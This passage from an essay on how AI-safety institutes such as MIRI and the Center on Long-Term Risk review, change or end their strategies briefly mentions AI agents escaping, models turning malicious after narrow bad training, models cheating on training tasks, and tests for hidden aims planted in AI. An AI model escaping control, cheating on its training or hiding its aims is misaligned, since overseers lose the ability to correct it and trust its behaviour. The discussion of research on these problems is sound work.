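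The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. ChatGPT, the extinction statement, OpenAI's escaped agents and Coxon's resignation all drew attention to AI risk, and MIRI controlled none of them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) themselves describe many of the year's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. The book may have helped people understand these events when they happened, but so did films and other writers.

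Reviewers disagreed about the book's quality. Transformer's reviewer had hoped for a book that would lead to real policy action and concluded that this one would not. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* found that roughly the first two-thirds repeated arguments made between 2005 and 2008. That is a fair criticism of a book for specialists, but most of this book's readers had never seen those arguments. The criticism would be more serious if evidence about modern AI had weakened the arguments.

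In November 2026 MIRI and the agency Don't Panic launched donotaccept.ai, an advertising campaign with a video planned for cinemas and posters in New York. rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the video never defines superintelligence and gives no reason to think it would kill anyone. Most people already agree that extinction is bad, so an advertisement that only makes them feel this again may change nothing. Others replied that many people respond to emotion before arguments, and that when nobody advertises a problem, it can seem that nobody cares about it.

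MIRI could test which side is right by surveying people before and after the campaign, in New York and in a similar city without the posters, on whether they could explain the danger. In late 2025 it was planning to hire someone to measure which messages worked. Ideally, it would have hired that person before designing the campaign, because planning a comparison is much easier than reconstructing one.

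### A smaller revision at the Center on Long-Term Risk

Some institutes need a new research agenda but not a new strategy. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI, especially suffering on a vast scale. In 2025 it narrowed its work to two main topics while its leadership was changing.

The first topic is the undesirable personas that AI models can take on. Researchers have found that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour may start to act maliciously in unrelated situations. The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to the original paper on this effect and led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. With this method, trainers explicitly ask the model for the bad behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a general trait.

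The second topic is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how two parties bargain that leave neither worse off than under their old way of bargaining. For example, two AI systems that might fight over a resource could agree in advance to give it to whichever would have won, avoiding the destruction of a fight. The Center has begun drafting policies that would encourage AI companies to build systems that bargain like this.

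After staff left, the organization gave most of its wider community-building lower priority but kept its summer fellowship. It planned to hire a coordinator in 2026 to resume the community-building.

The Center kept the same goal and main strategy from 2024 to 2026, so its earlier donors would still recognise it. Its work on personas also has better outside support than most of what MIRI did between 2017 and 2020. Anthropic, for example, found that inoculation prompting worked against a related problem, in which models cheat on their training tasks. The bargaining proposals have not yet had such a test. The departures make it hard to tell how much the new focus came from evidence and how much from who was left to do the work. A small institute can reasonably choose a focus that suits the abilities of its remaining staff, provided it says that this is the reason.

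### How to review a strategy

A review should start with the assumptions behind the current plan. The institute should have written these down when it adopted the plan, because people remember their old beliefs as closer to their present ones than they actually were. MIRI's published predictions show how this can work even in basic research, where progress is hard to measure.

Each assumption needs a date and a result that would count against it. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggested that people who fear an AI catastrophe should rethink their focus if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as in 2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a chosen level. But Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically" the same, so the test has no threshold as exact as a price, and people on both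 sides could look at 2028 and claim to be right.

The next table gives illustrative thresholds for an institute that advises legislators and advertises to the public.

| Assumption | Result that would count against it | When to check | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators' staff will use its draft bill | No office has asked for a change or a briefing after 40 meetings | After six months | Change the bill or approach different offices |
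| Its advertisements explain the danger | People who saw them can explain it no better than people who did not | After a four-week trial | Rewrite them before buying more |
| Donors will support the new work | They pledge less than half the cost of the planned team | Before hiring | Start with a smaller team |
| There are at least three years before transformative AI | Two independent forecasts put the median sooner | When the second appears | Stop projects that need longer |

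Some events should trigger a review before its scheduled date. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic's progress, Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) put the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows AI down. Jurkovic argued that most people in AI safety without technical jobs were working on plans that would pay off too late. Hethought they should instead try to win a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months, by persuading AI companies or the California government, or Washington if a much worse accident happened.

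In the simple model from the worked example, a median of 15 months gives a two-year project about a one-in-three chance of finishing in time. With the 9-year median from MIRI's poll, the chance would be 86%. An institute that accepts Jurkovic's forecast should therefore end some projects, but it should also allow for the time it takes to change course. MIRI needed more than two years to go from its new strategy to a published book, and an institute that started a similar change now would probably finish after Jurkovic's median date. It would do better to choose work its present staff can start within weeks, such as using existing contacts at AI companies.

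The next step is to consult people who expect the plan to fail. MIRI consulted more than 20 outsiders in 2013, but the secrecy of its 2017 programme made this much harder. An institute with confidential work can still show it to two or three critics who promise not to share it. At least one should be someone who would not be disappointed if the programme ended. MIRI seems to have learned that it needs outside critics, since it says it wants to keep talking to highly technical readers, partly because only they can hold it to a high standard (MIRI, 2024).

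A small trial should come before a large commitment. MIRI could have run ten of its 2013 workshops for about $50,000, less than a year's pay for most researchers. Its interview and article in early 2023 also served as unplanned trials. A research institute that is considering advocacy could lend two people to an experienced group for three months. The trial should test the weakest step in the plan. For example, an institute that doubts legislators will act would learn little from holding a well-attended public lecture.

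Leaders should announce a change of course to staff first, then to donors, then to the public. In 2020 MIRI told its supporters that its main programme had failed and that it would not hold a fundraiser until it had a firmer plan. In 2024 it admitted that it did not know whether donors who had paid for research would pay for communications, and asked them. Both messages let people make their own choices. The April Fool's announcement did not, and some readers were still arguing almost two years later about whether it was honest. If a donor gave money for the old work, the institute should ask the donor before spending it on the new work.

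The think tank then has to decide who stays. When MIRI scaled back in 2020, some researchers left, some tried to rescue parts of the old programme and others explored new ideas. A rescue attempt preserves knowledge in case the leaders are wrong, but it needs its own end date, or the failed programme will continue under another name. Retraining suits people who want the new job and could do it reasonably well within a few months. A mathematician who dislikes public speaking will probably do more good at another institute, and it is kindest for the director to say so early and provide enough notice and money for a proper job search.

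### Learning, drift, money and pride

An institute has learned something if its leaders can name the belief they gave up and the evidence that changed their minds. They usually also lose something by making the change. MIRI's 2020 verdict passes this test, since Soares and Yudkowsky gave up work they had chosen and led.

A think tank is drifting when its projects change but nobody can say which belief changed. Each step looks reasonable because it follows from the last grant, the last hire or the latest news. Comparing the current plan with the one from three years ago will usually reveal the drift. From the published record, it would be hard to show that MIRI's community-building phase wasn't drift, though its leaders may have had reasons they did not write down.

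The order of events can suggest whether an institute is following money. If a funder announces a programme in March and the institute decides in April that the topic is important, that is suspicious. MIRI's turn to advocacy seems to pass this test, because it changed its plans without knowing who would pay for them. Money did affect its 2017 turn. Soares wrote that better funding had allowed MIRI to try new directions, which is a normal use of money as long as the directions came from the researchers.

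Pride is harder for leaders to see in themselves. Proud leaders keep moving the deadline, blame every bad result on a lack of time or staff, and assume their critics have not understood. MIRI's confident 2018 account of its research had some of these features, but its leaders stopped the research within about two years. They have been far more willing to change their methods than their diagnosis. Since the mid-2000s, MIRI has tried community-building, mathematics, engineering and advocacy in response to much the same argument about why AI would be lethal.

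The diagnosis may be right, and it has also helped MIRI raise money. According to Astral Codex Ten, when Scott Alexander was making grants for AI work and asked why he should fund MIRI instead of better-connected groups, MIRI answered "moral clarity". But moral clarity is a poor substitute for testing the diagnosis. MIRI could publish a list of results that would make it substantially less worried, such as a method of inspecting advanced AI that repeatedly finds hidden aims planted by other researchers. If no result could do so, donors should know that they are funding a view that evidence won't change.

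### When closing is better

The most useful question for a board is whether it would found the institute today with the same staff and plan. If it wouldn't, and nobody can describe a plan that would change its answer, the money and people could probably do more elsewhere. An institute should also close if its reputation or disputes would damage any new plan, or if it has only enough money left to pay its staff through an orderly closure. FHI and the Center for AI Policy both had few options left by the time they closed.

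MIRI had a fair case for closing in 2021. It had no main plan, and it then spent at least $10.8 million over two years while it looked for one. It stayed open because its leaders thought the problem too important to abandon and because its staff had rare experience. Whether they were right depends largely on the effects of the book and the treaty work, which nobody can yet measure. MIRI also had a founder whose article became the most visited page of a national magazine. Few other institutes have a founder who can reach so many readers, so they should be wary of copying its decision.

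A board can limit the search for a new plan. It might allow nine months and a fixed sum, keep enough in reserve to pay staff and finish publications, and agree to close the institute unless an outside critic and at least one donor find the new plan convincing. During the search, the institute can lend its researchers to other groups. If it closes, they will already have somewhere to work, and the institute can publish its unfinished work with a note on what failed.
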